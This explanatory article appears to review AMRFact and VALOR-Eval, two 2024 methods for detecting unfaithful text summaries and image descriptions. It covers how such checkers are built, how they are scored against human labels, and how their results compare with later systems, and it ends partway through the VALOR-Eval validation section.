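# Nanyun Peng and Haoyi Qiu on measuring unfaithful summaries and image descriptions

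## What counts as an unfaithful output, and how a checker is tested

Language models summarise documents, and vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, describe pictures. Both can produce fluent sentences with details that the source document or picture does not support. An output is faithful if it agrees with its source. People can judge this by comparing the two, but that is slow and expensive, so researchers build automatic checkers and then have to test how far they can be trusted.

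Nanyun (Violet) Peng and Haoyi Qiu published two such measures in 2024. Peng is an associate professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where she directs the language research group PLUSLab. Qiu is her doctoral student and was a master's student when both papers appeared as preprints. *AMRFact* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a checker for text summaries that was trained on deliberately corrupted examples. Qiu and Peng wrote it with Kung-Hsiang Huang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Jingnong Qu of UCLA. They posted it in November 2023 and presented it in June 2024 at NAACL, the conference of the North American chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) scores image descriptions both for what they invent and for what they leave out. Qiu and Wenbo Hu contributed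 equally to that paper, which they wrote with Zi-Yi Dou and Peng, all at UCLA. They posted it in April 2024 and published it that August in the Findings of ACL, a companion volume to the main conference proceedings.

### Faithful is not the same as true

Suppose an article reports that the Eiffel Tower will close on Monday because its staff are on strike, and a model writes the summary "The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, will close on Monday because of a strike." The tower did open in 1889, but the summary is unfaithful because the article doesn't say so. If the article had misprinted the opening year as 1899 and the summary had repeated it, the summary would be faithful even though the year is wrong.

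Real test data contain such cases. One summary that Qiu and colleagues used to test AMRFact begins "Former Wales captain Martyn Williams". Williams did captain the Welsh rugby team, but the article never mentions it, and annotators marked the summary unfaithful.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two standards out formally. Take an output *a*, break it into separate claims, and let *R* be the text to check it against. Then:

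- *a* is unfaithful if it contains any claim that *R* does not support;
- *a* is factually incorrect if it contains a claim that *R* contradicts, or a claim that is specific enough to check and is false.

Most outputs either pass both tests or fail both. An otherwise correct output that adds a true detail, like the 1889 above, fails the first and passes the second. The definitions also distinguish claims that the source contradicts (intrinsic hallucinations) from claims that it doesn't address (extrinsic hallucinations), which may be true or false.

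The right standard depends on the task. Faithfulness is usually the target for summaries, as Valjakka and colleagues themselves say, because someone who reads a summary in place of the article wants to know what is in the article. For trivia questions, the target is truth, since the person asking wants a correct answer.

Researchers use "hallucination" both for output that the source doesn't support and for output that is factually wrong. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how the word first described machine translations unrelated to the source text and spread to almost any false statement by a model. In their example, a model is given a passage which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no address. A summarisation researcher might count that as a hallucination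 because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might not. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the word for both kinds of failure. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 studies in which people judged hallucinations. Checking against the source was by far the most common practice. Seven papers checked against outside knowledge, and in eleven the surveyors could not tell what the standard was.

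"Factuality" is also used in different senses. Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, reserve it for agreement with the world and note that researchers often conflate it with faithfulness. The AMRFact paper uses it for agreement with the source document. The VALOR-Eval paper's abstract describes hallucinations as "factually incorrect", but its score depends only on what is in the image. Both papers measure faithfulness, and a definition of hallucination that fits both is plausible content that the source does not support.

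### Why counting shared words fails

Traditional automatic measures of summary quality do not use the source. ROUGE, the standard one, compares a summary with a reference, a summary of the same document written by a person. Its common versions count shared words or two-word sequences, or find the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), every paper that introduced a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used only ROUGE.

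Metrics based on word overlap with a reference count all words equally. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, give the example "I am writing my paper in Vancouver". Inserting "not" after "am" reverses the meaning but keeps all seven original words and five of the six two-word sequences. A good paraphrase may also score badly because it shares few words with the reference, as *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) points out. A summary that gets its one important fact backwards can therefore score higher than an accurate one that uses different words.

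### The main kinds of checker

**Entailment models.** One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The council rejected the plan on Tuesday" entails "The council rejected the plan" and contradicts "The council approved the plan". It neither entails nor contradicts "The mayor liked the plan". An entailment model takes the source as its premise and the summary, or one sentence of it, as its hypothesis, and estimates the probability of each of these three relations. AMRFact is a model of this kind.

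*Faithful by Design* (2026) used this method to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, which three language models wrote for different audiences. An entailment model checked every sentence, with the trial record as the premise. Each summary's score was the share of its sentences with an entailment probability above one half. This score is easy to compute and interpret, but a wrong dose lowers it no more than a wrong adjective does.

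Wang and colleagues proposed QAGS, which uses question answering to check a summary against its source and doesn't need a reference summary. One model writes questions about the summary, normally 20 of them. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the score is the average similarity of the paired answers. In one of their examples, the question is who scored a first try of the season. The answer from the summary is Kevin Sinfield, but the answer from the match report is Joel Moon, so the check reveals the error and shows where it is.

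**Splitting into claims.** A single verdict on a long output is not very informative when the output is mostly right, so some checkers break the text into small claims and check each one. Liu and colleagues give an invented example of a news story about a company whose revenue of $2.1 billion was below what analysts expected. According to the summary, the company exceeded expectations and its chief executive praised the results. The researchers extract three claims from the summary. The revenue figure is right, but the other two claims contradict the story.

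This can lose the connection between claims. For example, a summary may put two events from the source in the wrong order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a checker that also models the relations between facts, described in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. It outperformed earlier fine-grained methods by over 8%.

The newest approach is to use a large language model as a judge, prompting it to score or compare outputs. This needs no special training. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found that a basic model judge was competitive with leading specialised detectors on answers drawn from retrieved documents, though all the detectors had ample room to improve.

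A model judge's verdicts can depend heavily on how the prompt defines an error. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then ran seven model judges on the same answers with different prompts. They measured agreement with the human labels using kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. When the prompt asked for faithfulness to a short reference answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, it scored between 0.62 and 0.78. The scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed little, from 0.69–0.74 to 0.71–0.76, apparently because it interpreted the first prompt more loosely.

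They also tried a strict entailment model, which flagged 468 answers that people had judged correct and missed only six incorrect ones. The model and the human labels disagreed so often because the model measured faithfulness to the references, while the labels recorded whether the answers were true. The references were also only a few words long, so almost any full sentence added something to them. Faithfulness and truth should diverge less often when the source is a whole article.

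### Testing a checker against people

To test a checker, researchers need outputs that people have already labelled faithful or unfaithful. The checker scores each output. The researchers use some of the outputs to choose a cut-off score between faithful and unfaithful, then count how often the resulting verdicts match the human labels on the rest.

Simple accuracy misleads when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose people have labelled 90 summaries faithful and 10 unfaithful. A checker that passes everything matches the labels 90 times in 100, for an accuracy of 90%, and it is useless. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on the faithful items and its accuracy on the unfaithful ones. Here that is 100% and 0%, so the balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for guessing. Now take a checker that passes 72 of the 90 faithful summaries and catches 7 of the 10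 unfaithful ones:

| | Passes everything | Second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries passed | 90 of 90 (100%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Unfaithful summaries caught | 0 of 10 (0%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 79% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |

The second checker is worse by simple accuracy and far better by the balanced figure, which is the one that the AMRFact paper reports.

These tests treat the human labels as correct, but the labels are often wrong. When Wang and colleagues had three people judge each summary, agreement between them was 0.51 on one set of news summaries and 0.34 on another, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Of the 64 human evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, 27 reported no agreement figure. Qiu and colleagues reviewed 50 summaries that people had labelled unfaithful and AMRFact had passed, and concluded that the human label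 was wrong in 30% of them. They were judging their own checker, so they were not neutral, but if the figure is even roughly right, some of the checkers' apparent errors are mistakes in the labels, and small differences between checkers mean little.

For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the model judges' verdicts. Verdicts from Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, differed from the annotator's labels on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. Those from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B differed on up to 29%.

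Some measures give a score on a scale instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and researchers usually report how well these scores correlate with human scores. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the automatic score rises in an exact straight line with the human one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 for QAGS and 0.18 for the version of ROUGE that counts two-word sequences. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in human scores that a straight-line fit explains, about 30% and 3%. On a second collection, of more heavily reworded summaries, the correlations fell to 0.17 and 0.09.

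A high correlation shows that outputs people score higher tend to get higher automatic scores too, but the automatic scores can still be consistently too high or too low. For example, a measure that is always exactly 20 points too generous correlates perfectly with the human scores. A high correlation also doesn't show that the measure works equally well on outputs from other models. These limits matter for VALOR-Eval, which bases much of its case on correlations.

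### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of the items a system flags that it is right to flag. Recall is the share of the items it should flag that it does flag. The second checker in the table flagged 25 summaries as unfaithful, and 7 of them were, so its precision was 28%. It caught 7 of the 10 unfaithful summaries, so its recall was 70%. Its balanced accuracy of 75% doesn't show that most of the summaries it flagged were faithful.

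*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a real case of the same pattern. Three people judged 200 answers to questions from web searches, and the researchers compared those judgements with a ROUGE cut-off and with a model judge, GPT-4o mini. Both methods had a recall of 96% for wrong answers, but the judge's precision was 74% and ROUGE's was 40%, so three in five of the answers ROUGE flagged were correct. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

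Precision and recall also apply to image descriptions. Suppose a photograph shows a woman, a bench, a dog, a tree and a building, and a model describes "a woman on a bench with a cat". Two of the three things in the description are in the photograph, so its precision is 67%. The description mentions two of the five things in the photograph, so its recall is 40%. The description "a bench" would have perfect precision but a recall of only 20%. VALOR-Eval's faithfulness score is a form of precision. Its coverage score is a form of recall, measuring the share of what people annotated in the image that the description mentions.

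## AMRFact: training a summary checker on corrupted meaning graphs

An entailment model trained only on pairs of single sentences does badly when the premise is a whole news article. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tested one on summary sentences they had labelled by hand, and its balanced accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing. To do better, a model needs thousands of articles paired with both faithful and unfaithful summaries. Faithful summaries are easy to find because some news sites publish summaries of their own articles, but people have to read the article to label a summary as unfaithful. Researchers therefore create unfaithful summaries by putting errors into good sentences. AMRFact introduces the errors in a new way and filters out the attempts that fail.

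### Earlier ways of making bad summaries

Kryściński and colleagues altered sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles by rule. Their program added or deleted "not", swapped one pronoun for another, or replaced a name or number with another from the same article. This takes little effort, and FactCC, the checker they trained on the results, scored 74% on their test set. But the rules don't account for meaning, and in one of the team's examples they turn "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

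Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *Falsesum*, trained a language model to write the errors instead. They blanked out parts of a human-written summary and had the model fill the gaps using a shuffled list of phrases from the article, with the correct ones removed. From a summary about two Pennsylvania judges who pleaded guilty to fraud, the model produced "Many of the children face federal fraud charges."

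To see how natural the errors looked, they trained a classifier to tell good summaries from corrupted ones without seeing the article. It was right 82% of the time on FactCC's data and 69% on Falsesum's. A checker trained on FactCC's data can therefore learn to spot many of the corrupted summaries by their bad writing alone, which helps little when a summariser writes fluently.

When Falsesum's creators checked 200 of its corrupted summaries by hand, between 14% and 19% were still faithful to the article. Users can also choose between only two types of error, those that scramble the article's content and those that add new content. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo classify 1,000 of Falsesum's summaries and found only five discourse-link errors, in which the summary gets the order of events or their cause wrong.

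Peng's group had already tried another approach in *DEAM* (Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues, 2022), which converted human conversations into graphs of their meaning, damaged the graphs, turned them back into text and trained a classifier to recognise the damage. On one test set, the classifier's scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 with human ratings of coherence. The correlation was only 0.29 to 0.32 when the same classifier's training errors came from shuffling or replacing whole utterances. On a second test set the advantage was smaller, 0.19 against 0.14 or 0.15. Peng is the only author that *DEAM* and AMRFact have in common.

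### Corrupting the graph

The graphs are in Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which records who did what to whom, when and why, and leaves out most of the grammar. The AMRFact paper's main example is a summary of an article about the tennis player Martina Hingis. Lightly reworded, it reads "Hingis has ended a two-year ban after testing positive for cocaine at Wimbledon in 2007." With plain-English labels in place of AMR's numbered roles, the graph looks roughly like this:

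```
end
  doer: Hingis
  thing ended: ban
      person banned: Hingis
      duration: 2 years
  time: after
      test
          person tested: Hingis
          result: positive
          substance: cocaine
          occasion: Wimbledon, 2007
```

One model parses the summary into the graph, a program changes something in it, and a second model writes a new sentence from the altered graph. Qiu and colleagues use five types of error from FRANK, an earlier classification of the mistakes that summarisation models make. Changing one element at a time gives:

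| Error type | Change | Corrupted summary |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | end → begin | Hingis has begun a two-year ban after testing positive for cocaine at Wimbledon in 2007. |
| Entity | Hingis → Kournikova | Kournikova has ended a two-year ban after testing positive for cocaine at Wimbledon in 2007. |
| Circumstance | 2007 → 2014 | Hingis has ended a two-year ban after testing positive for cocaine at Wimbledon in 2014. |
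| Discourse link | after → before | Hingis has ended a two-year ban before testing positive for cocaine at Wimbledon in 2007. |
| Out of article | Wimbledon → All England Club | Hingis has ended a two-year ban after testing positive for cocaine at the All England Club in 2007. |

The program can make most of these errors in more than one way. For a predicate error, it adds or removes a negation, or substitutes an opposite from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations. For an entity error, it can also swap the doer and the receiver of an action. A circumstance error may strengthen a statement, for example by changing "permit" to "obligate", and a discourse-link error may reverse cause and effect. Replacement names, dates and places come from the article, except in out-of-article errors, where they must not appear in it.

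The graph makes it easier to swap who does an action and who receives it. The program exchanges two labels, and the second model writes a new sentence to fit, so the program doesn't have to rearrange the original sentence and repair its pronouns and verb forms. GPT-4 Turbo rated the coherence of 200 corrupted summaries each from AMRFact and FactCC on a scale of 1 to 5. AMRFact averaged 3.01 and FactCC 2.24. Qiu and colleagues don't report a coherence score for Falsesum, which is the stronger rival on coherence.

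Two rows of the table are doubtful as training examples. One says that Hingis began a two-year ban after testing positive. This contradicts the original summary but not the article, which reports that she was suspended for two years for the positive test. The last row is arguably true because the All England Club hosts Wimbledon, though it uses a name that the article doesn't. The paper makes this substitution in a different sentence, about Hingis and Anna Kournikova playing doubles again.

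### Filtering and training

Some corrupted summaries still mean the same as the original, and others no longer have much to do with the article. Qiu and colleagues remove both kinds with a filter. Let *D* be the article, *S⁺* the original summary and *S⁻* the corrupted one. The filter keeps *S⁻* only if

- *N*(*S⁺*, *S⁻*) < 0.9, where *N* is an entailment model's score for whether *S⁺* entails *S⁻*, and
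- *B*(*D*, *S⁻*) > −1.8, where *B* is BARTScore.

BARTScore is the average log probability that BART, a summarisation model, assigns to each successive piece of the sentence when it is given the article. A score of −1.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about 17% per piece, so the second condition removes sentences that are very unlikely under BART as summaries of that article.

Neither condition tests whether the article entails the corrupted summary. A sentence like "Hingis began a two-year ban" could pass both, because it differs from the original summary and fits the article well.

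The program made 141,570 corrupted summaries. The final data set has 13,834 training items and 2,000 validation items. Half of all the items are faithful, so the data set uses only about 7,900 of the corrupted summaries, or 5.6%. Predicate and entity errors make up 70% of those 7,900, and discourse-link errors make up 3.7%, or fewer than 300 examples.

The checker is RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model already trained on entailment between sentences. Qiu and colleagues trained it further on pairs of article and summary, labelling original summaries "entailment" and corrupted ones "contradiction". Because people wrote the originals and a model wrote all the corrupted summaries, the checker could learn to recognise that model's style instead of the errors. A classifier that doesn't see the article, like the one Utama and colleagues used, would test for this, but the AMRFact paper doesn't report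 one.

### The 2023 results

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) introduced AggreFact, a benchmark that pools nine sets of human-labelled summaries and sorts them by the age of the model that wrote them. Qiu and colleagues tested on the newest group, AggreFact-FtSota, which contains summaries by BART and other models of its generation. One half covers articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN/DM). The other covers XSum, a collection of one-sentence summaries that paraphrase heavily. These are some of the balanced accuracies, in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals:

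| Checker | CNN/DM | XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMRFact | 72.3 ± 2.5 | 64.1 ± 1.8 | 68.2 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4 Turbo) | 69.9 ± 3.5 | 65.8 ± 1.9 | 67.9 |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 67.8 ± 4.1 | 63.9 ± 2.4 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv (sentence entailment) | 61.0 ± 3.9 | 65.0 ± 2.2 | 63.0 |
| Best ChatGPT prompt | 56.3 ± 2.9 | 62.7 ± 1.7 | 59.5 |

AMRFact had the highest average, but its lead of 0.3 points over G-Eval, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, is well within the margins of error. A small model from 2019, trained on fewer than 14,000 examples, therefore performed about as well as GPT-4 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues write that AMRFact ties for the best score on XSum, but their table shows both G-Eval and SummaC-Conv ahead of it.

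The CNN/DM score depends on very few unfaithful summaries. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, count 57 unfaithful summaries among the 558 in a later version of that test set. If the proportions were the same in 2023, each unfaithful summary caught adds almost 0.9 points to a checker's balanced accuracy, and AMRFact's lead over G-Eval on CNN/DM is equivalent to catching about three more. Results also vary a lot between the benchmark's smaller collections. QAFactEval beats AMRFact by 16 points on two of the XSum collections but loses to it by 68 points on a set of 34 CNN/DM summaries.

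### Does the gain come from the graphs or the filter?

Qiu and colleagues also applied their filter to the FactCC and Falsesum data and retrained the same kind of model on each. The average scores were:

| Training data | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 57.4 | 65.8 | 8.4 |
| Falsesum | 52.6 | 56.0 | 3.4 |
| AMRFact | 61.1 | 68.2 | 7.1 |

Filtering adds 7 or 8 points to two of the three. Using AMR graphs instead of FactCC's rules adds 3.7 points without the filter and 2.4 with it. The filter therefore contributes more than the graphs, and FactCC's clumsy word swaps do about as well as QAFactEval once they are filtered. The graphs do seem to give better examples, since AMRFact scores higher than FactCC with a filtered set about a sixth the size.

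Falsesum's low score is hard to explain. Utama and colleagues found the opposite ranking on four other benchmarks, where training with Falsesum's data gave an average of 74%, compared with 69% for FactCC's. They used a smaller model, mixed the data with ordinary entailment examples and tested on a different selection of summaries. The filter may also suit Falsesum less well, because Qiu and colleagues chose its two cut-offs for the best score on AggreFact's validation data and used them for all three data sets.

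They explain AMRFact's advantage mainly by its coverage of error types. When they removed one type at a time from the training data, the average fell from 68.2% to:

- 66.5% without entity errors
- 66.0% without predicate errors
- 64.9% without circumstance errors
- 64.6% without out-of-article errors
- 63.4% without discourse-link errors

Oddly, the rarest error type matters most. FactCC's rules produce no discourse-link errors, yet FactCC's filtered data gave 65.8%, more than AMRFact's data gave without those errors. Some of the drop may be chance variation between training runs. Utama and colleagues averaged five runs for every setting because single runs were unstable.

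### What AMRFact misses

Of AMRFact's 50 reviewed misses, 30% were labelling errors. Another 14 were summaries with information from outside the article, and in eight of them that information was true, as with the rugby captain Martyn Williams. Qiu and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa learned such facts in its original training and relied on them instead of the article. They suggest training on negative examples that are true but unfaithful.

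They list other limits too. The training data come from English news, and they did not test the checker for political or gender bias. The models that translate between text and graphs limit the quality of the corrupted summaries. Ghazarian and colleagues had found that these models make mistakes with verb tense and the passive voice because AMR doesn't record them. The training data also contain no pronoun errors, because AMRFact works on single sentences, where a pronoun rarely has anything to refer back to.

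### FIZZ and the trouble with comparing tables

In April 2024, before the AMRFact paper appeared at its conference, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2024) reported in *FIZZ* an average of 71.0% on AggreFact-FtSota. FIZZ replaces pronouns with the names they stand for, has a language model split the summary into short claims, and checks each claim against the article's sentences with an entailment model. If no single sentence supports a claim, it tries groups of up to three sentences. The summary gets the score of its lowest-scoring claim. This shows the user which claim failed, but one badly worded claim can give a faithful summary a low score. FIZZ is also slow, since replacing the pronouns alone takes a model with 11 billion parameters.

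On CNN/DM the two systems are level, at 72.6% for FIZZ and 72.3% for AMRFact. FIZZ's advantage is all on XSum, where it scored 69.3% against 64.1%, and there the confidence intervals don't overlap. FIZZ is probably better on XSum, but Yang and colleagues did not run AMRFact themselves, and the two papers disagree about systems that both include:

- AlignScore, an entailment-style checker, gets 60.3% on XSum in the AMRFact paper and 69.6% in the FIZZ paper.
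- DAE, which checks grammatical relations one by one, averages 63.7% and 67.8%. Qiu and colleagues chose a version trained on synthetic data, while Yang and colleagues used one trained on human labels.

Qiu and colleagues also write that they set separate score thresholds for CNN/DM and XSum, whereas Yang and colleagues describe a single threshold. Yet eight rows of baseline scores are identical in the two tables, so either both teams describe the same procedure in different words or one team compares its system with scores obtained under other rules. The choice of thresholds affects the comparison. Thresholds appear to have been set differently for another table in the FIZZ paper, where SummaC-Conv's average on the same summaries rises from 63.0% to about 68.7%, slightly above AMRFact's.

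### Text checkers in 2026

The scores from 2023 and 2024 are now history. The main public comparison today is LLM-AggreFact, a leaderboard of 29,320 claims from eleven data sets, among them the CNN/DM and XSum summaries from AggreFact-FtSota. In November 2026 its top five places belonged to "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability and write no text. Hobbs and Hinson's GauntletScore combines two of these with a general-purpose frontier model and averages 79.5% over the eleven sets, level with the best single model, nimble-v4-max. They sell GauntletScore, but they have released its verdicts on every claim, so anyone can check the score. On the two summary collections, the old and new figures are:

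| Checker | Year | CNN/DM | XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMRFact | 2023 | 72.3 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4 Turbo) | 2023 | 69.9 | 65.8 | 67.9 |
| FIZZ | 2024 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 73.1 |
| Frontier model alone (sample) | 2026 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 75.7 |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 76.5 | 75.0 | 75.7 |

The newer systems score far higher than AMRFact on XSum. On CNN/DM, AMRFact's score is still higher than those of the six systems with the best overall averages after GauntletScore. It also beats the 70.1% of FactCG, a small trained checker from 2025 that comes second in the CNN/DM column. But AMRFact had the advantage of a cut-off tuned on validation data from the same collection, while GauntletScore used one setting for all eleven sets. The CNN/DM set also has only 57 unfaithful summaries, so even GauntletScore's figure has a confidence interval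 from 69.8% to 83.0%.

Long summaries with one wrong detail remain difficult. One of the decision models alone caught 21 of the 57, and GauntletScore caught 33. Hobbs and Hinson found 15 CNN/DM summaries that GauntletScore judged correctly and the single model misjudged. For eight of them, the correct judgment depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. FIZZ addresses the same problem by splitting summaries into separate claims.

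Large general-purpose models have become much better judges since 2023, but specialised models have kept up with them. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the frontier model alone scored 79.6% and the two decision models scored 78.7% and 77.8%. The frontier model caught 80% of unsupported claims, compared with about 67% for the decision models, but it also wrongly rejected more supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson also describe RAIM, a panel of ten small open models that scored 2.9 points below a frontier judge on eight benchmarks at about 1/64 of the price.

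Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, found that a larger judge can do worse than a smaller one given the same evidence. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got 156 right, mainly because it declined to decide more often. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a test that added more and more factual errors to answers and measured whether the scores fell accordingly. Model judges generally did worse than the other methods, including one in which a language model split the answer into sentences and a small entailment model checked them.

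These results suggest using a checker that is cheap to run for most cases and an expensive one for the rest. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes such a system for judging model outputs in general, in which a decision model passes low-confidence cases to a stronger judge. GauntletScore does something similar, though it still sent about four in five claims to the frontier model. When the two decision models confidently agreed that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time.

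AMRFact appears little in this later work. Hobbs and Hinson do not list it among earlier checkers, and it is not among the specialised rivals named in *InFi-Check* (2026), which include AlignScore, MiniCheck and FactCG. FIZZ has lasted better. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) uses it both to choose between candidate summaries and to score the results. Peng's group moved on to SynCheck, which detects unfaithful sentences while a model is still generating text. Training on specific types of error has survived, though. InFi-Check's checkers, built on 8-billion-parameter models, are trained to identify the type of error as well as detect it, using the FRANK classification from which Qiu and colleagues took their five types.

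## VALOR-Eval: scoring what an image description invents and what it omits

The best-known measure of hallucination in image descriptions is CHAIR, a metric from 2018. It works on photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have labelled 80 types of object. A program searches a description for those types and their listed synonyms, then reports two rates:

- CHAIRᵢ is the share of object mentions that refer to something absent from the photograph.
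- CHAIRₛ is the share of descriptions that contain at least one such mention.

Qiu and colleagues designed VALOR-Eval to correct two faults in CHAIR. First, CHAIR has a fixed vocabulary of 80 object types. If a model describes a potato that isn't in a photograph of a kitchen, CHAIR misses the error because potatoes are not on the list. It also ignores colours, numbers and positions. Second, CHAIR doesn't measure recall, so a model can score well by describing little.

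AMBER, a benchmark from 2023, counted omissions before VALOR-Eval did. Its Cover score measures coverage of objects. But AMBER relies on lists of words prepared in advance, including objects that models are likely to invent, while VALOR-Eval accepts any wording.

### Choosing images that invite mistakes

The accompanying benchmark, VALOR-Bench, has 211 photographs in five groups, all annotated by hand:

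| Group | Images | What the annotations record |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 50 | Everything visible, in the foreground and background |
| Attributes of things | 27 | Colour and number, such as two green apples |
| Attributes of people | 34 | Number of people and colours of their clothes |
| Position | 50 | Relations such as "the bed is to the left of the table" |
| Relative size | 50 | A ranking such as bed, table, cup |

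Models learn which things usually appear together, and may then report one when they see only the other. To find photographs that would provoke this, Qiu and colleagues used GQA, a large set of annotated images, to calculate

*P*(feature | object) = frequency(feature, object) / frequency(object)

where a feature can be another object, an attribute or a relation. Suppose plates appear 1,000 times in the data, 600 times with a fork and twice with a computer mouse. Given a plate, the probability of a fork is 60% and that of a mouse is 0.2%. The researchers picked objects whose probabilities were very uneven, then looked for images that showed the object with a rare companion and without its usual ones. Here that means a plate and a mouse but no fork.

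One of their photographs, very close to this example, shows a plate, a knife and a glass on a table, with a computer mouse beside the plate. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, generated a description that included a fork to the left of the plate and the conclusion that the table was set for a meal.

GQA has few annotations of attributes, so for those two groups the researchers searched a stock-photo site instead, guided by the same statistics.

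### Extracting, matching and counting

Each group has its own prompt. The one for objects is a request for a detailed description of everything in the foreground and background. GPT-4 then turns the description into a list of features, leaving out abstractions such as "atmosphere". In a second step, it compares this list with the annotations and records two kinds of match. A direct match has the same meaning, as with "plaid shirt" and "checkered shirt". In a broader match, the description is correct but less specific, as with "red clothes" for a red dress.

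Let *F*ᴿ be the features extracted from the description, *F*ᴳ the annotated features, *D*ᴹ the direct matches and *D*ᴮ the broader ones. Then

- faithfulness = |*D*ᴹ ∪ set(*D*ᴮ)| / |*F*ᴿ|
- coverage = |set(*D*ᴹ)| / |*F*ᴳ|

where "set" removes duplicates. Suppose GPT-4 extracts 10 features from a description, of which 6 match directly and 1 matches broadly, and the image has 20 annotated features. Faithfulness is 7/10, or 70%, and coverage is 6/20, or 30%.

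Vague words can raise faithfulness but not coverage. If the description had used a vaguer word for each of the six direct matches, its faithfulness would still be 70%, but its coverage would be zero.

The three unmatched features count as invented, even if one of them is a real object that the annotators overlooked. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored one model with COCO's labels and again with their own denser labels, which cover 160 types of object. With the denser labels, the hallucination rate fell from 15.1% to 11.8%, and coverage fell from 64.3% to 50.5%. VALOR-Bench's annotators tried to list everything visible, which should reduce the problem, but no list of a photograph's contents is complete.

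In the size group, if a description doesn't rank the objects, the prompt allows GPT-4 to treat the order in which it mentions them as a ranking from largest to smallest. A model can therefore lose points for a comparison it didn't make.

### The 2024 results

Qiu and colleagues tested ten models, all now long superseded. These are the averages over the five groups, in per cent:

| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage |
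|---|---|---|
| Emu2 | 75.0 | 8.1 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 67.1 | 22.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 62.1 | 21.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 61.3 | 25.9 |
| BLIVA | 59.2 | 19.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 58.7 | 23.2 |
| CogVLM | 58.2 | 25.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 55.6 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4V | 54.6 | 28.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 v2 | 50.4 | 19.8 |

Emu2 was the most faithful model and had by far the worst coverage. GPT-4V had the best coverage and the second-lowest faithfulness. (The paper's prose gives GPT-4V a faithfulness score of 61.6%, which is its score for objects only, and a coverage of 54.3% for people's attributes, where the results table has 23.8%.)

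The researchers see a trade-off in which some models gain accuracy by saying less, but the table's support for this depends heavily on one model, Emu2. The correlation between faithfulness and coverage is −0.65 across all ten models and almost exactly zero without Emu2. MiniGPT-4 v2 was weak on both measures, and InternLM-XComposer2 had the second-best faithfulness and average coverage.

The prompt may also partly explain Emu2's result. Qiu and colleagues used only one prompt per group, and they acknowledge that some models may not have learned to follow such instructions or may need different wording. They also acknowledge that the benchmark omits many kinds of attribute and relation, and that any biases in GPT-4 are likely to affect the scores.

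### How strong is the validation?

To see whether GPT-4's scores agree with people's, the researchers had both score InstructBLIP's descriptions. The correlations were:

| Group | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Attributes of things | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Attributes of people | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Position | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Relative size | 0.92 | 0.98 |

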